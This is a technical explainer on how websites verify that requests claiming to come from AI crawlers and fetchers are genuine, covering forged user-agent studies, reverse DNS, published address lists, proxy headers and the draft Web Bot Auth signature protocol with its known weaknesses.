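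A smaller case in HUMAN Security's study does not depend on whether OpenAI's list was complete. A blog about AI received over 7,000 unmatched requests a day, mainly under the names of Perplexity's, Mistral's and OpenAI's fetchers. They came from more than 10,000 addresses in three blocks, all belonging to one content delivery network, a company that relays traffic for other websites. Each address sent ten requests on average, and 61% sent only one or two. HUMAN Security infers that the attacker used serverless functions, small programs that a cloud company runs on its own machines on demand. Their requests can leave from thousands of different addresses.

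As with GreyNoise's scanners, rival companies are unlikely to have left the same addresses off their lists. The remaining innocent explanation is that the blog itself sat behind that content delivery network and the log mistakenly recorded the network's addresses instead of the visitors'. A bot-detection company would normally correct for that, although the study doesn't discuss it.

### How academic studies handled forged names

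Researchers who study whether bots obey robots.txt have to separate forged requests from genuine rule-breaking. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues recorded about 3.9 million requests to 36 websites run by their institution between 12 February and 29 March 2025. For privacy, they stored each IP address only as a hash (a scrambled code), so they could not check it against published lists of bots' addresses. They also recorded the network each request came from. If 90% of a bot's traffic came from one network, they treated requests under its name from other networks as likely forgeries.

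By this test, 381 of 15,132 Baiduspider visits (2.5%) and 33 of 9,103 Googlebot visits (0.4%) were suspect. On Forrester's new site, 692 of 799 Googlebot requests (87%) failed verification. The institution's sites attracted far more genuine Googlebot visits, and its security filters may have stopped some impostors before they reached the log.

Kim and colleagues' network test misses any forger who rents a machine from the cloud provider that the real bot uses. Applied to the ChatGPT-User traffic in HUMAN Security's study, it would flag only the 0.05% of requests that came from outside Microsoft's network, while the address list flagged about 16.4%. The test would greatly undercount forgery if HUMAN Security is right about the attackers, but it would be closer to the truth than the address list if that list was badly incomplete.

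For many bots, an address check was not possible at the time. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists 24 AI names that appear in robots.txt files. Three were tokens with no crawler behind them, and only nine of the other 21 had published addresses. ClaudeBot and PerplexityBot were not among the nine, but both had lists by the time Forrester checked in 2026. Any increase in reported forgery over those years could therefore be partly because more names could be checked.

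*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) traced text in chatbots' answers to the requests that had collected it from the researchers' websites. It traced text from Qwen, the chatbot from the Chinese company Alibaba, to requests under the name Googlebot and to others with an ordinary Chrome user-agent string. The study leaves open whether a scraper working for Qwen forged Google's name or the real Googlebot collected the page and Qwen picked up the text from Google's search results. The second explanation would be much more likely if the requests came from Google's published IP addresses.

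Chen and colleagues created test pages with a unique web address for each service, then asked that service about the page. They used the web address and time of each incoming request to match it to a service, without relying on bot names or IP addresses. This let them recognise xAI's fetcher, which sent a median of six requests per question under ordinary browser strings from more than a thousand networks. A count of traffic under AI bot names would miss all of those requests. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers used their own names and came from one or two cloud networks.

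The same method could measure $m$, the unknown in the calculation above. A researcher would ask ChatGPT about many such pages and check the source address of each resulting request against OpenAI's list for that day. The share of requests from unlisted addresses would show how much genuine traffic an address check rejects.

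## Checking the network address: reverse DNS and published address lists

A website can check a visitor's source address in two ways. It can look up the address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of host names, to see whether it belongs to a machine in the bot operator's domain, or it can look for the address in a list that the operator publishes. Neither method requires any change to the bot, but both sometimes reject genuine requests.

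### Looking up the address in both directions

DNS mostly serves to turn a host name into an IP address, which is a forward lookup. It also holds records that turn an address back into a host name, which is a reverse lookup. Forward-confirmed reverse DNS combines the two. Suppose a visitor that calls itself Googlebot connects from 66.249.66.1, an address that Google uses as an example. The two lookups return:

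```
reverse   66.249.66.1                      ->  crawl-66-249-66-1.googlebot.com
forward   crawl-66-249-66-1.googlebot.com  ->  66.249.66.1
```

After the first lookup, the site checks that the host name is in a domain Google uses for this crawler, here googlebot.com. After the second, it checks that the result matches the original address. The visitor passes only if both checks succeed.

The second lookup is necessary because whoever controls a block of addresses also controls its reverse records and can put any host name in them. Someone running a scraper at 203.0.113.9 could name that address crawl-203-0-113-9.googlebot.com, and a site that stopped after the reverse lookup would mistake the scraper for Googlebot. But only Google can create forward records under googlebot.com, so the forward lookup would find either no address or a different one. According to TrustMyIP, a site with address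 lookup tools, most explanations of the method leave this step out.

The site also has to check that the host name ends in ".googlebot.com", not just that it contains "googlebot.com". The owner of example.net controls the name googlebot.com.example.net and its forward record, and so could pass both lookups.

Google's instructions are a little loose here because they accept names in googlebot.com, google.com or googleusercontent.com, the three domains its various bots use. Some names in googleusercontent.com belong to machines that fetch pages for Google Cloud customers, for example to load news feeds for a customer's website. A site that accepted all three domains for every Google bot could therefore mistake a customer's application for Googlebot. Google's table of host names is stricter and lists only googlebot.com names for Googlebot and the other common crawlers.

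Google (2006) recommended reverse DNS as an alternative to publishing a list of addresses. Its crawl team had moved Googlebot to new addresses a couple of years earlier, and had trouble reaching all the webmasters who had hard-coded the old range. With reverse DNS, Google can move the crawler and update the records itself. Bing (2012), Microsoft's search engine, refused to publish a list for the same reason, and warned that sites with hard-coded addresses might already be blocking its crawler. Both companies later published lists. Google released its first Googlebot list in November 2021, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Googlebot's IP Addresses In JSON File Officially From Google* (2021).

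Google and Apple, which both run AI crawlers, still document reverse DNS alongside their address lists, as Microsoft does for Bingbot. Applebot, Apple's crawler, uses names in applebot.apple.com, and Bingbot uses names in search.msn.com. Amazon documents both methods for AmazonAdBot, which scans pages that carry Amazon's advertising, but its page for its other three bots, last updated on 26 October 2026, gives only lists. An older page, *How to Identify Amazonbot*, still gives reverse DNS steps for Amazonbot, and a site owner who follows them may be relying on records that Amazon no longer maintains.

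OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish host names for their crawlers. A reverse lookup on a genuine GPTBot or ClaudeBot address may return nothing, or a generic name from the cloud company hosting it. Machines rented by the company's other customers have similar names, so the lookup cannot confirm that the visitor is the bot.

The method also fails if the operator's own records are wrong. Microsoft promised that host names for its earlier crawler, MSNBot, would end in search.live.com. Search Engine Roundtable's *MSNBot Reverse DNS Test Fails Requirements* described a visit from a Microsoft address whose host name was by1sch4030208.phx.gbl instead. Any site that enforced the check would have blocked the real crawler. A forum moderator found two reverse records for addresses in that range, so the result could depend on whether the site's software read both.

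### Testing an address against a list

A published address list is a file of CIDR blocks. The site downloads the file for the exact name in the user agent string, checks whether the visitor's address is in one of the blocks, and updates its copy on a schedule. GreyNoise advises putting one person in charge of each list, because an outdated copy causes false alarms about the real crawler.

In HUMAN Security's example from OpenAI's list, 40.84.221.208/28, the first 28 bits are fixed and the last 4 are free, so the block holds 16 addresses, from 40.84.221.208 to 40.84.221.223. Another address that begins with 40.84.221 is in the block only if its last number, divided by 16 and rounded down, gives 13. For 40.84.221.0 the result is 0, so it is outside the block. It is also outside the neighbouring block, 40.84.221.224/28, where the result is always 14.

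Anthropic's largest block, 216.73.216.0/22, has 10 free bits, so it holds $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ addresses, from 216.73.216.0 to 216.73.219.255. A visitor from 216.73.219.7 passes the check, but one from 216.73.220.7 fails, even though the two addresses look similar in a log.

The large operators currently publish these lists, most of which GreyNoise links to from its report on the credential scanners:

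| Operator | Published address lists |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | A separate file for GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot, OAI-AdsBot (which checks pages advertised on ChatGPT) and ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | One file for ClaudeBot, Claude-User and Claude-SearchBot |
| Google | Five files: common crawlers such as Googlebot, special crawlers such as AdsBot, two groups of user-triggered fetchers, and user-triggered agents |
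| Perplexity | A separate file for PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User |
| Amazon | A separate list for Amazonbot, Amzn-SearchBot, Amzn-User and AmazonAdBot |
| Apple | One file for Applebot |
| Microsoft | One file for Bingbot |

A published address list can confirm which company sent a request without showing which of its bots did. According to TrustMyIP, several blocks appear in both the GPTBot list and the OAI-SearchBot list, so an address in one of them could belong to either crawler. Anthropic publishes a single file for its three bots, so an address in it could belong to any of them. In both cases the site has to trust the company about which bot sent the request. This hardly matters for detecting impostors, but it matters a good deal to a publisher who wants to refuse training and stay in AI search results. A firewall rule against Anthropic's addresses would block all three bots, so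 the publisher has to make that distinction in robots.txt.

Anthropic advises against blocking IP addresses to opt out of crawling, because a blocked crawler cannot read the site's robots.txt file.

No internet standard requires operators to publish a list. *Crawler best practices*, a draft by Illyes, Kühlewind and Kohn, would have asked all crawler operators to publish their crawlers' addresses in a standard format (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google On Good Web Crawler Attributes*), but it expired in October 2026. A separate draft, *A JSON-Based Format for Publishing IP Ranges of Automated HTTP Clients* (Illyes, 2026), proposed the format in April.

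### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic now links to a list of crawler addresses from its help page, and states that a crawler with an address on the list comes from Anthropic. Wright, in *Verify ClaudeBot IP Addresses*, dates the list to some time after 20 February 2026. When Liu, Luo and colleagues surveyed AI crawlers in 2025, ClaudeBot was among those without published addresses. Many web pages for site owners still carry the outdated claim that Anthropic has no list.

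In August 2026 Wright found 23 blocks in the file, covering 1,091 addresses. Eighteen blocks were single addresses in Google's cloud, three were small blocks in Microsoft's, and one was a single address that Wright didn't classify. The remaining block was 216.73.216.0/22. Wright stresses that 78% of the blocks are in Google's cloud, which is true, but those 18 addresses make up less than 2% of the total. The /22 block accounts for 94%. (None of this gives the share of ClaudeBot's traffic that comes from each, since one busy address can send more requests than a thousand idle ones.)

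The out-of-date pages do more harm when they suggest a substitute for the list. AI Pay Per Crawl's *ClaudeBot Crawler Profile* says that there is no comprehensive list of ClaudeBot's addresses and that any ClaudeBot request from outside Amazon's cloud is forged. A site that followed this advice would reject genuine requests from every listed address in Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and would accept forged ClaudeBot requests from any machine an attacker rented from Amazon.

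Another page on the AI Pay Per Crawl site does give an official range for ClaudeBot, 160.79.104.0/23, but Anthropic's *Inbound IP addresses* lists it as the range for the company's own services, such as the interface that customers' software uses to reach Claude. That range contains none of the addresses in 216.73.216.0/22 or in Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so a site that admitted only this range would block at least 1,090 of the 1,091 addresses that Wright counted. Wright also found a bot database that assigned ClaudeBot three blocks totalling 196,608 addresses, none of them on Anthropic's list.

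### Checking only the hosting company

The Amazon rule and the confusion about Google's cloud both come from checking only which network an address belongs to. Each large network on the internet has an autonomous system number, such as AS8075 for Microsoft's cloud, and free tools can look up the number for any address. This check is appealing because it needs no address list and rarely goes out of date.

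A network lookup identifies whose network a visitor is using, which may not belong to the company running the bot. Wright describes site owners who see ClaudeBot in their logs, look up the network, find Google Cloud, and block the visitor as an impostor, although both the lookup and the bot's name were correct. The lookup can mislead even for Anthropic's own address block. In August 2025, *Prefix Overview*, from RIPE NCC, the organisation that allocates addresses in Europe, showed that Amazon's network announced the block to the rest of the internet. The registration record, reproduced in Connected's *216.73.216.5*, names Anthropic as the holder since June 2024.

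The check also lets in any impostor who rents a machine from the same cloud company. HUMAN Security believes the senders of the unmatched ChatGPT-User requests did this.

### Stale and incomplete lists

A site's copy of an address list can go out of date without warning. In August 2026, Apple expanded its Applebot file from 12 address blocks to 33, and from 2,400 addresses to 7,056, without announcing the change. PPC Land reported it after a monitoring tool from the consultancy Merj detected it. A site still using a copy from July would recognise about a third of the listed addresses and treat genuine requests from the rest as forged.

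The file gave 31 July as its creation time, but the monitoring alert came in mid-August, so software that looked for a recent date could have missed the new blocks. Comparing the blocks themselves is safer. According to PPC Land, OpenAI's GPTBot file still carried the date 30 October 2025 in August 2026. Ryan Siddle of Merj says that OpenAI has expanded its addresses several times, so either the date is unreliable or the additions were in OpenAI's other files and the GPTBot addresses did not change in those ten months.

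How long a genuine address can go unrecognised depends on both parties' schedules. If an operator updates its file every $p$ days and a site downloads it every $s$ days, a new address may be missing from the site's copy for up to

$$p + s \text{ days}$$

provided the operator starts using the address before listing it. In March 2025 Google went from weekly to daily updates. For a site that downloads the file daily, that cut the longest delay from eight days to two. An operator that lists addresses before using them can reduce the delay to $s$, or even to nothing. The same sum gives the longest time for which an address that the operator has given up still passes.

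Downloading an address list frequently does not help if the operator leaves some of its addresses out. Apple illustrates reverse DNS with the address 17.58.101.179, which resolves to an applebot.apple.com name that resolves back to the same address. PPC Land noticed that this address is in none of the 33 blocks in Apple's file. Unless the example is obsolete, Apple's list leaves out genuine Applebot addresses. Microsoft has a similar problem with Bingbot. Wright reports that its reverse DNS check, address file and online verification tool can give different results for the same address.

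Lists may also omit a whole address format. Anthropic's file has no IPv6 blocks, so no IPv6 visitor can match it, and Wright's tool reports such visitors as inconclusive. Wright adds that every other major operator publishes IPv6 blocks, but PPC Land found none in OpenAI's GPTBot file that same month. If these crawlers use only IPv4, every IPv6 visitor claiming to be one of them is an impostor. Anthropic's help page doesn't mention whether its crawlers use only IPv4, so Wright seems right to treat the result as inconclusive.

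People trust Perplexity's published address lists less than any other operator's. Cloudflare reported in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* that customers who had blocked both of Perplexity's bots still found it reading their pages. TrustMyIP therefore treats a PerplexityBot request from an unlisted address as only weak evidence of forgery. The evidence may be stronger than that, because the requests Cloudflare described came from unlisted addresses but used an ordinary Chrome name, presumably to avoid recognition. They don't show that Perplexity also sends requests from unlisted addresses under the name PerplexityBot, which would defeat the purpose of the disguise.

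### What a match proves

A match proves that the connection came from an address the operator claims, or claimed when the site last downloaded the list. Usually that means the operator's bot sent the request. Anthropic's statement about its list covers only matches, and the company does not say that a crawler from any other address must be fake. Wright sensibly concludes that a failure should lead the owner to look at the visitor's behaviour, but overstates slightly in calling a match conclusive.

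One reason is that operators rent many of the addresses they list. Meunier and Major point out that the cloud company owns such an address and publishes it in its own ranges. The operator then publishes it again, but little ties the operator's list to whoever is using the machine. If the operator gives up an address, the next customer to rent it passes the check until the operator removes the entry and the site refreshes its copy of the list. On some platforms, several customers use the same address at once. Cloudflare gives the example of its own Workers service, which runs customers' small programs on shared machines. An operator that listed addresses from such a service would also vouch for the other customers using them.

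An operator can avoid this by buying its own addresses, but Meunier and Major note that buying them is expensive and slow, requires specialist knowledge, and may bring a bad reputation from a previous owner. Anthropic has done so for most of the addresses on its list. Because the registry lists Anthropic as the holder of 216.73.216.0/22, Amazon can't simply pass those 1,024 addresses to its next customer, as Google or Microsoft could with the 66 addresses in their clouds.

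A match also doesn't show who prompted the request. The real ChatGPT-User fetches pages from the same addresses for anyone who asks ChatGPT a question, including people with bad intentions.

Address checks are harder for sites behind a proxy, such as a content delivery network or load balancer. The proxy accepts the visitor's connection and opens a second one to the site's server, so the server receives the connection from the proxy's address. As TrustMyIP explains, testing that address against Googlebot's ranges fails every time. The proxy therefore records the visitor's address in a header, usually X-Forwarded-For, and the server checks that address instead.

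But a header is only text, and the visitor may have sent one of its own. Many proxies add the address they observed to the end of whatever the header already contains. If a visitor at 203.0.113.9 sends a header containing 66.249.66.1, the server receives:

```
X-Forwarded-For: 66.249.66.1, 203.0.113.9
```

A server that reads the first entry finds a genuine Googlebot address, which passes both reverse DNS and the list check. With a single proxy, the server should read the last entry, the only one the proxy wrote. It should also refuse connections that bypass the proxy, since a visitor that connects directly can write the entire header. The TCP handshake protects the source address of a connection, but not a copy of that address in a header.

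### Speed and upkeep

A site can compare an address with a few hundred blocks in memory in a tiny fraction of a second, without using the network. Forward-confirmed reverse DNS takes two queries to other people's servers, and the first may go to a server run by the visitor's own network, which can be slow or never answer. The site must either keep the visitor waiting or send the page before the check finishes. Google recommends DNS lookups for occasional checks and lists for large numbers of requests, and TrustMyIP gives the same advice for long log files.

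The site can save time by storing the result for each address, which helps most when visitors reuse addresses. GreyNoise's scanners used 824 addresses for well over a million sessions, so 824 pairs of lookups would have covered all of them. In HUMAN Security's study, most of the 10,000 addresses that sent requests to the AI blog sent only one or two, so a site with similar traffic would be making new lookups almost constantly.

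Reverse DNS needs less upkeep than a published list because the crawler's operator maintains the records and the site has no file to refresh. If a crawler supports both methods, a site can check the list first and use reverse DNS only for addresses that aren't on it. Most genuine requests then pass immediately, and an Applebot address missing from Apple's list can still pass. GPTBot and ClaudeBot have only one address check, so this fallback isn't available for them. The site should treat a lookup that times out as inconclusive, because otherwise a brief DNS fault would block real crawlers.

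### Agents with no address range

Both methods work only if the operator knows in advance the addresses of the machines its bot runs on. This is true of crawlers, user-triggered fetchers, and browser agents that run on a company's own servers. Google publishes an address list for user-triggered agents, and Anthropic has a separate help article on how its hosted browser, Claude-Agent, identifies itself.

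Other browser agents run on the user's own computer. CHEQ, which sells bot detection, cites Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas, which are complete browsers, and the Claude and Manus browser extensions. CHEQ believes the industry is moving towards such agents, partly because users dislike typing passwords into a browser on someone else's machine, and partly because running a virtual machine for every session is expensive.

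An agent of this kind uses the person's own internet connection, cookies and signed-in accounts. OpenAI could not publish a useful address list for Atlas, because the list would have to contain the home, office and mobile addresses of everyone who uses it, and would change whenever someone switched Wi-Fi networks. It would also match those people when they were browsing for themselves, since the agent and its user have the same address. Proof that the agent is present therefore has to come from the request or the visitor's behavior.

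## Checking a cryptographic signature: Web Bot Auth step by step

In Web Bot Auth, the IETF's draft protocol, the bot signs parts of each request and the site checks the signature against the operator's published key. Because the signature is part of the request, the site can check it whatever address the request comes from.

Web Bot Auth builds on RFC 9421, *HTTP Message Signatures*, a standard for signing chosen parts of any HTTP message. In May 2025, Meunier (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, told the IETF's HTTP specialists about two drafts that applied the standard to bots. That October, the IETF's steering group (IESG) announced a working group on the subject in *WG Action* (2025).

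The drafts met resistance at the group's November meeting in Montreal. According to the IETF (2025) minutes, several participants wanted to define the problem first, and the chairs skipped the detailed proposals. Brian Campbell suggested mutual TLS as a method that would take fewer resources. In mutual TLS, the client proves its identity with a certificate while setting up the encrypted connection. Meunier and Major prefer signing the request because the signature stays with it when a proxy passes it on, whereas the client's encrypted connection ends at the proxy.

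The working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, so pages that call it an individual draft are out of date. It is still not a standard. The authors can revise it at any time, and this version expires on 5 March 2027. The work is also late. The schedule on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page set April 2026 as the date for sending a finished specification to the steering group.

### The three headers

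The draft includes test vectors, which are worked examples with fixed values that programmers use to check their software. One of them signs a request to example.com with Ed25519, a common signature method with short keys. The bot adds three headers to its request. In outline, with the signature cut short, they are:

```
Signature-Agent: agent2="https://signature-agent.test"
Signature-Input: sig2=(covered components);parameters
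Signature: sig2=:RdNFx5Bj...:
```

Signature-Agent gives the site where the operator publishes its keys. Signature-Input lists what the bot signed and the signature's parameters. Signature holds the signature itself, which is 64 bytes encoded as text.

The brackets in Signature-Input list the covered components, the parts of the request that the signature protects. Here they are @authority, which is the site's host name (example.com), and the entry in the Signature-Agent header. Every bot must cover its Signature-Agent entry, along with either @authority or @target-uri, the full address of the page.

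The parameters come after the brackets. The test vector has six:

| Parameter | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| created | 1735689600 | The time when the bot made the signature |
| keyid | Begins with poqkLGiy | Identifies the key that verifies the signature |
| alg | ed25519 | Names the signature method |
| expires | 4889289600 | The time when the signature stops being valid |
| nonce | Begins with n9p433xm | A random value meant for a single use |
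| tag | web-bot-auth | Separates these signatures from those that software makes for other purposes |

Both times count seconds from the start of 1970, so the bot created this signature at midnight on 1 January 2025, and it expires 36,500 days later, in December 2124. Meunier and Major chose the distant date to keep the example valid, and they warn developers not to copy it.

The keyid is the key identifier, a hash of the public key:

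$$\text{keyid} = \text{SHA-256}(\text{public key})$$

Anyone who has the public key can recompute its identifier, so a site does not have to trust the operator's label. Recomputing would expose an error in the draft itself, where two sample directories list the same public key under different identifiers, at least one of which must be wrong.

The test vector also departs from the current rules, which require a signature's label to match the label of its Signature-Agent entry. It uses sig2 for the signature and agent2 for the entry, probably because it predates that requirement.

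### The text that the bot signs

The bot can't sign the whole request as sent, because proxies on the way may add or reorder headers. Instead it builds a short text, the signature base, from the covered components and the parameters. For the test vector, the text has three lines. The first two contain the covered components:

```
"@authority": example.com
"signature-agent";key="agent2": "https://signature-agent.test"
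```

The third line repeats the list of covered components and all six parameters from Signature-Input.

The bot signs this text with its private key but does not send the text. The site rebuilds the text from the request it receives. If somebody copies the three headers into a request to example.org, that site's first line will contain example.org, and the signature will not match. Nobody can extend the expiry time either, because it is in the last line of the signed text.

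The signed text in this example leaves out the path, the method (such as GET or POST), the body and the user agent string, so any of these can change without invalidating the signature. A bot with a valid key of its own can sign a request, write GPTBot in the User-Agent header and pass the check. A site that verifies signatures therefore has to log and judge the sender by the directory's address, not by the name in the user agent string.

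### Verifying the request

The site's side of the work goes roughly like this:

1. It parses the three headers. If it can't, it may return an error.
2. It looks for a signature with the tag web-bot-auth and can ignore others.
3. It looks for a stored key that belongs to this directory and has this key identifier. If it has none, it can download the key directory.
4. It rebuilds the signature base and runs the Ed25519 check with the public key.
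5. It confirms that the signature has not expired.

The Signature-Agent header contains only the operator's host name. The site adds a fixed path to it and downloads `https://signature-agent.test/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`. The file for this example, with its long values shortened, is:

```
{"keys": [{"kty": "OKP", "crv": "Ed25519",
           "kid": "poqkLGiy...", "x": "JrQLj5P_...", "use": "sig"}]}
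```

The value after x is the public key, and kid is its identifier. RFC 9421 includes the private half of this key for programmers, so anybody can sign with it. Meunier and Major recommend that sites reject the key in real traffic.

Checking a signature has three possible outcomes. The signature is verified if every check succeeds. It is invalid if the site has what it needs and a check fails, for example because the signature has expired or somebody changed the host name. It is unverified if the site cannot decide, usually because it could not obtain the key. Treating unverified requests as verified would admit anyone who named a broken directory, while treating them as invalid would reject a genuine bot whenever its operator's directory went down. Meunier and Major would leave such requests to any other bot checks the site has.

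A bot's operator may not be able to tell which outcome it got. Whetstone (2026), in *Third-party Web Bot Auth crawler receives immediate 429s from OCI but succeeds residentially*, described a crawler that collects coffee listings from shops on Shopify, a platform that hosts online stores. It signed every request with a signature that lasted 60 seconds. The crawler read all 28 of its sources from a home connection but none from Oracle's cloud, where the shops it reached returned a "too many requests" error. Whetstone had checked a captured signature against the published key and found it valid, so the signature seemed unlikely to be the cause.

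Shopify's staff then found in their logs that their systems had failed to verify the signature in both runs. Shopify therefore treated neither as verified traffic, and its standard protections against automated traffic blocked the request from Oracle's cloud but not the one from the home connection. In its reply, Shopify did not explain that difference or say whether the signatures were invalid or merely unverified.

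Differences between versions of the protocol can cause failures of this kind. According to its instructions as of June 2026, Cloudflare accepts only an older form of Signature-Agent, a single address in quotation marks. It rejects the labelled entry that the current draft requires, such as `agent2="https://..."`, and the `key` parameter that a bot needs to cover that entry with its signature. A bot that follows the current draft exactly would therefore fail verification at Cloudflare, which is probably the best-known verifier. This might be what happened to Whetstone, since Shopify's shops sit behind Cloudflare according to Lumar, which sells a website crawler, but the forum thread doesn't include the exact headers.

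### Why the identifier is an address

Once a request passes verification, the site records the sender as the full web address of the directory it downloaded, and uses the key only to check the signature. Before the download, the address in Signature-Agent is an unverified claim, like any user agent string, and Meunier and Major say sites must not base any policy on it.

This arrangement lets operators replace their keys, which they should do regularly in case one has leaked unnoticed. The operator adds the new key to the directory, leaves the old one there for a while, and then removes it. The key identifier is a hash of the key, so it changes with every replacement, and a site that identified bots by their keys would treat this one as a new bot each time. The directory's address stays the same, so a site that identifies the bot by that address can preserve its reputation.

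In the draft's sample directory, a key is valid for 30 days and sites may cache the file for one day. So it would be sensible to publish each new key at least a day before using it, so that every site's copy includes it by then.

Signature-Agent can also point to a key file outside the standard path. The site then uses that file's address as the identifier, after removing any query string so that a bot can't get a new identity each time by adding ?1, ?2 and so on. This kind of address is weaker evidence of who is behind the bot. If example.com lets users upload files, the key file at example.com/alice/keys.json may be Alice's. The standard path is reserved for whoever runs the domain, so a key directory there can be attributed to them.

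Even then, the site knows only that someone with a key published at that address signed the covered text. An impostor can register a domain that looks like OpenAI's, publish a directory there and produce signatures that verify, so the site, or a registry it trusts, has to know which address is really OpenAI's. The protocol also doesn't stop a bot with a bad record from abandoning its address and starting again at another. Meunier and Major designed it for honest bots that want sites to recognise them.

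### The attack on careless key lookup

In step 3 above, the site looks for a key that belongs to the named directory and has the right identifier. Checking only the identifier would let an attacker pass as somebody else, even though no two keys share an identifier.

Suppose the attacker owns attacker.example and publishes a key there, and suppose the operator it wants to imitate is at victim.example.

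1. The attacker sends the site an honest signed request that names attacker.example. The site downloads the attacker's directory and stores the key under its identifier.
2. The attacker builds a new request that names victim.example in Signature-Agent, and signs it with the same key as before. Covering the Signature-Agent entry is no obstacle, because the attacker wrote the false name before signing.
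3. The site looks up the key identifier, finds the attacker's key in its store and runs the check, which succeeds.
4. The site records a verified request from victim.example.

The signature verifies correctly, but the site never checked whether victim.example publishes this key. The victim can't detect or stop this, even by changing or removing its keys, because the site never downloads the victim's key directory. This is worse for the victim than a forged user agent string, since the site's log now contains what looks like proof that the request came from the victim.

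To prevent this, Meunier and Major require sites to look up the directory address and the key identifier together. The site has stored the attacker's key for attacker.example but has nothing stored for victim.example, so it downloads the victim's directory and doesn't find the attacker's key. At most, it can then attribute the request to whoever holds the key.

According to the draft's change log, this rule was added in one of the 2026 revisions, so software written from the 2025 drafts may well lack it. A site is less exposed if it accepts only keys that operators have registered with it, as Cloudflare does, because the attacker would first have to register a key. Cloudflare also asks for a different key if the one submitted is already in its database.

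According to the IETF minutes, Jonathan Hoyland warned at the Montreal meeting that anyone can host anyone else's public key at their own address. An impostor could show a copied directory to a registry and claim the victim's bot as its own. Copying the public key would not let the impostor sign requests as the victim, and the victim's signed requests would still name the victim's directory.

An operator can guard against that by signing the directory too. When a site downloads the directory, the operator's server includes a signature made with each key listed there. Each signature covers the host name the site requested and a hash of the directory. An impostor at another address can copy the directory but can't make those signatures for its own host name. Cloudflare requires the signatures when an operator registers a bot. Meunier and Major recommend them, but don't require them, when the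 site itself downloads the directory.

### Replaying a captured signature

In a replay, an impostor reuses a signed request or signature that somebody has captured. The impostor needs only a copy of the three headers, not a key.

The minimum signature makes this quite powerful. Suppose a bot fetches `/articles/tides.html` from example.com at noon, with a signature that covers only the host name and the bot's Signature-Agent entry and expires after 24 hours. Somebody who obtains the headers can attach them to a POST request for the sign-in page, with any password in the body. The site rebuilds the same signature base, and the request verifies as the bot's. The impostor can send as many of these requests as they like until noon the next day.

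An attacker needs some access to capture the headers, because encryption hides them from anyone who is only watching the network. Meunier and Major advise sites to refuse signatures that arrive unencrypted. A site that receives a signature can't reuse it on other sites. The headers are more likely to leak through a log file that records them in full, a proxy that handles the decrypted request, or a tool that stores signatures for its customers.

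A short lifetime is the simplest protection against replay. The draft requires every signature to have an expiry time but only recommends a maximum of 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests that a minute is often enough. If the lifetime is too short, however, a slightly wrong clock can make a genuine signature look expired.

The bot can also cover more of the request, which limits what a captured signature is good for:

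| Addition to the minimum | What a replay can still do | Cost or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| @method | Use the same method on any page | A new signature for each method |
| @path | Request the same path with any query string | A new signature for each path |
| @target-uri | Request the same full address | Fails if a proxy reorders the query string |
| @query-param | Change only the query parameters left uncovered | Cloudflare does not support it |
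| Content-Digest, a hash of the body | Send only the same body | The bot must have the whole body before it sends any |
| Nonce that the site checks | Nothing, once the site has seen the original | The site must remember every nonce |

If the signature covered the method and the full address, an impostor who copied it from a request for an article could only use it to fetch that article again, not to reach the sign-in page. Meunier and Major did not require a hash of the body, partly because most bots send GET requests with no body.

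Signing each request separately also uses more bandwidth. Current versions of HTTP compress repeated headers, so a bot that reuses one signature sends it in full only once per connection. In the test vector, the two headers that would change with each request total about 365 characters before compression. That is small compared with most web pages, and Meunier and Major do not accept it as a reason for signatures to cover less of the request.

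The nonce is the only addition that can stop an exact repeat. It does nothing by itself, since the test vector contains one and a site could still accept that signature daily until 2124. The site has to record each nonce and reject any that it sees again before the signature expires. If signed requests arrive at a rate $r$ and each signature lasts for a time $L$, the site must hold about

$$N = r \times L$$

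nonces. At 100 requests a second, a lifetime of 24 hours means 8.64 million nonces, or about 550 megabytes if each is 64 bytes long, as in the test vector. A lifetime of one minute means 6,000 nonces and less than half a megabyte.

Storing used nonces is probably easier than sharing the record of them between servers. A large site has servers in many places, and an impostor could send copies of one request to two of them at the same moment. To catch this, both servers must check a shared record before accepting the request, which makes every request slower. Meunier and Major presented the nonce as the protocol's defence against replay in their slides for the Montreal meeting. The adopted draft lets each site decide whether to check for reused nonces and refers to RFC 9421 for the details.

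Some sites may prefer to check one signature and then give the bot a temporary pass, much as a person stays signed in after entering a password. This saves computing time, but someone can steal the pass and reuse it. The pass should therefore expire no later than the signature and give access to no more of the site than the signature covered.

### Stolen keys

A thief who copies the private key can sign new requests for any site from any machine. Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key. The operator can only remove the key from the directory and wait for sites to download the directory again.

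In the draft's example, sites keep their copies for one day. If the operator removes a stolen key at noon on Wednesday, a site that refreshed its copy a minute earlier will accept the thief's signatures until almost noon on Thursday. The thief could also use the key from the theft until the operator noticed, which may be much longer than a day.

Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only measure that acts faster than this. That is true for captured signatures, but short lifetimes don't help against a thief who has the key, because the thief can make a fresh signature every minute. Caching the directory for only an hour would help, because sites would then accept a removed key for an hour at most. However, the operator's server would have to answer 24 times as many downloads, and sites would depend more heavily on that server being up.

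Operators can limit the damage by giving each bot its own key and directory, which Meunier and Major advise anyway. Separate keys and directories would also let sites tell one company's bots apart, which Anthropic's single address file doesn't allow.

Signatures should be most useful for browser agents that run on people's own computers, because address lists fail for them, but it is not obvious where to keep the private key. If a company put one key inside a browser that millions of people install, somebody would extract it. If it gave each user a separate key, sites could track that person across the web, which is why Meunier and Major caution against keys tied to individuals. The company could keep the key on its own server and have the browser request a signature for each visit. It would then learn at least which sites the agent visits, and the agent could not sign anything while the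 server was down.

### Downloading the directory

The first time a bot visits a site, the site has to download a key file from an address supplied by a bot it has not yet verified. This step may fail because the domain does not exist, the server is down, the file contains no matching key, or the bot operator's own bot protection blocks the site's request.

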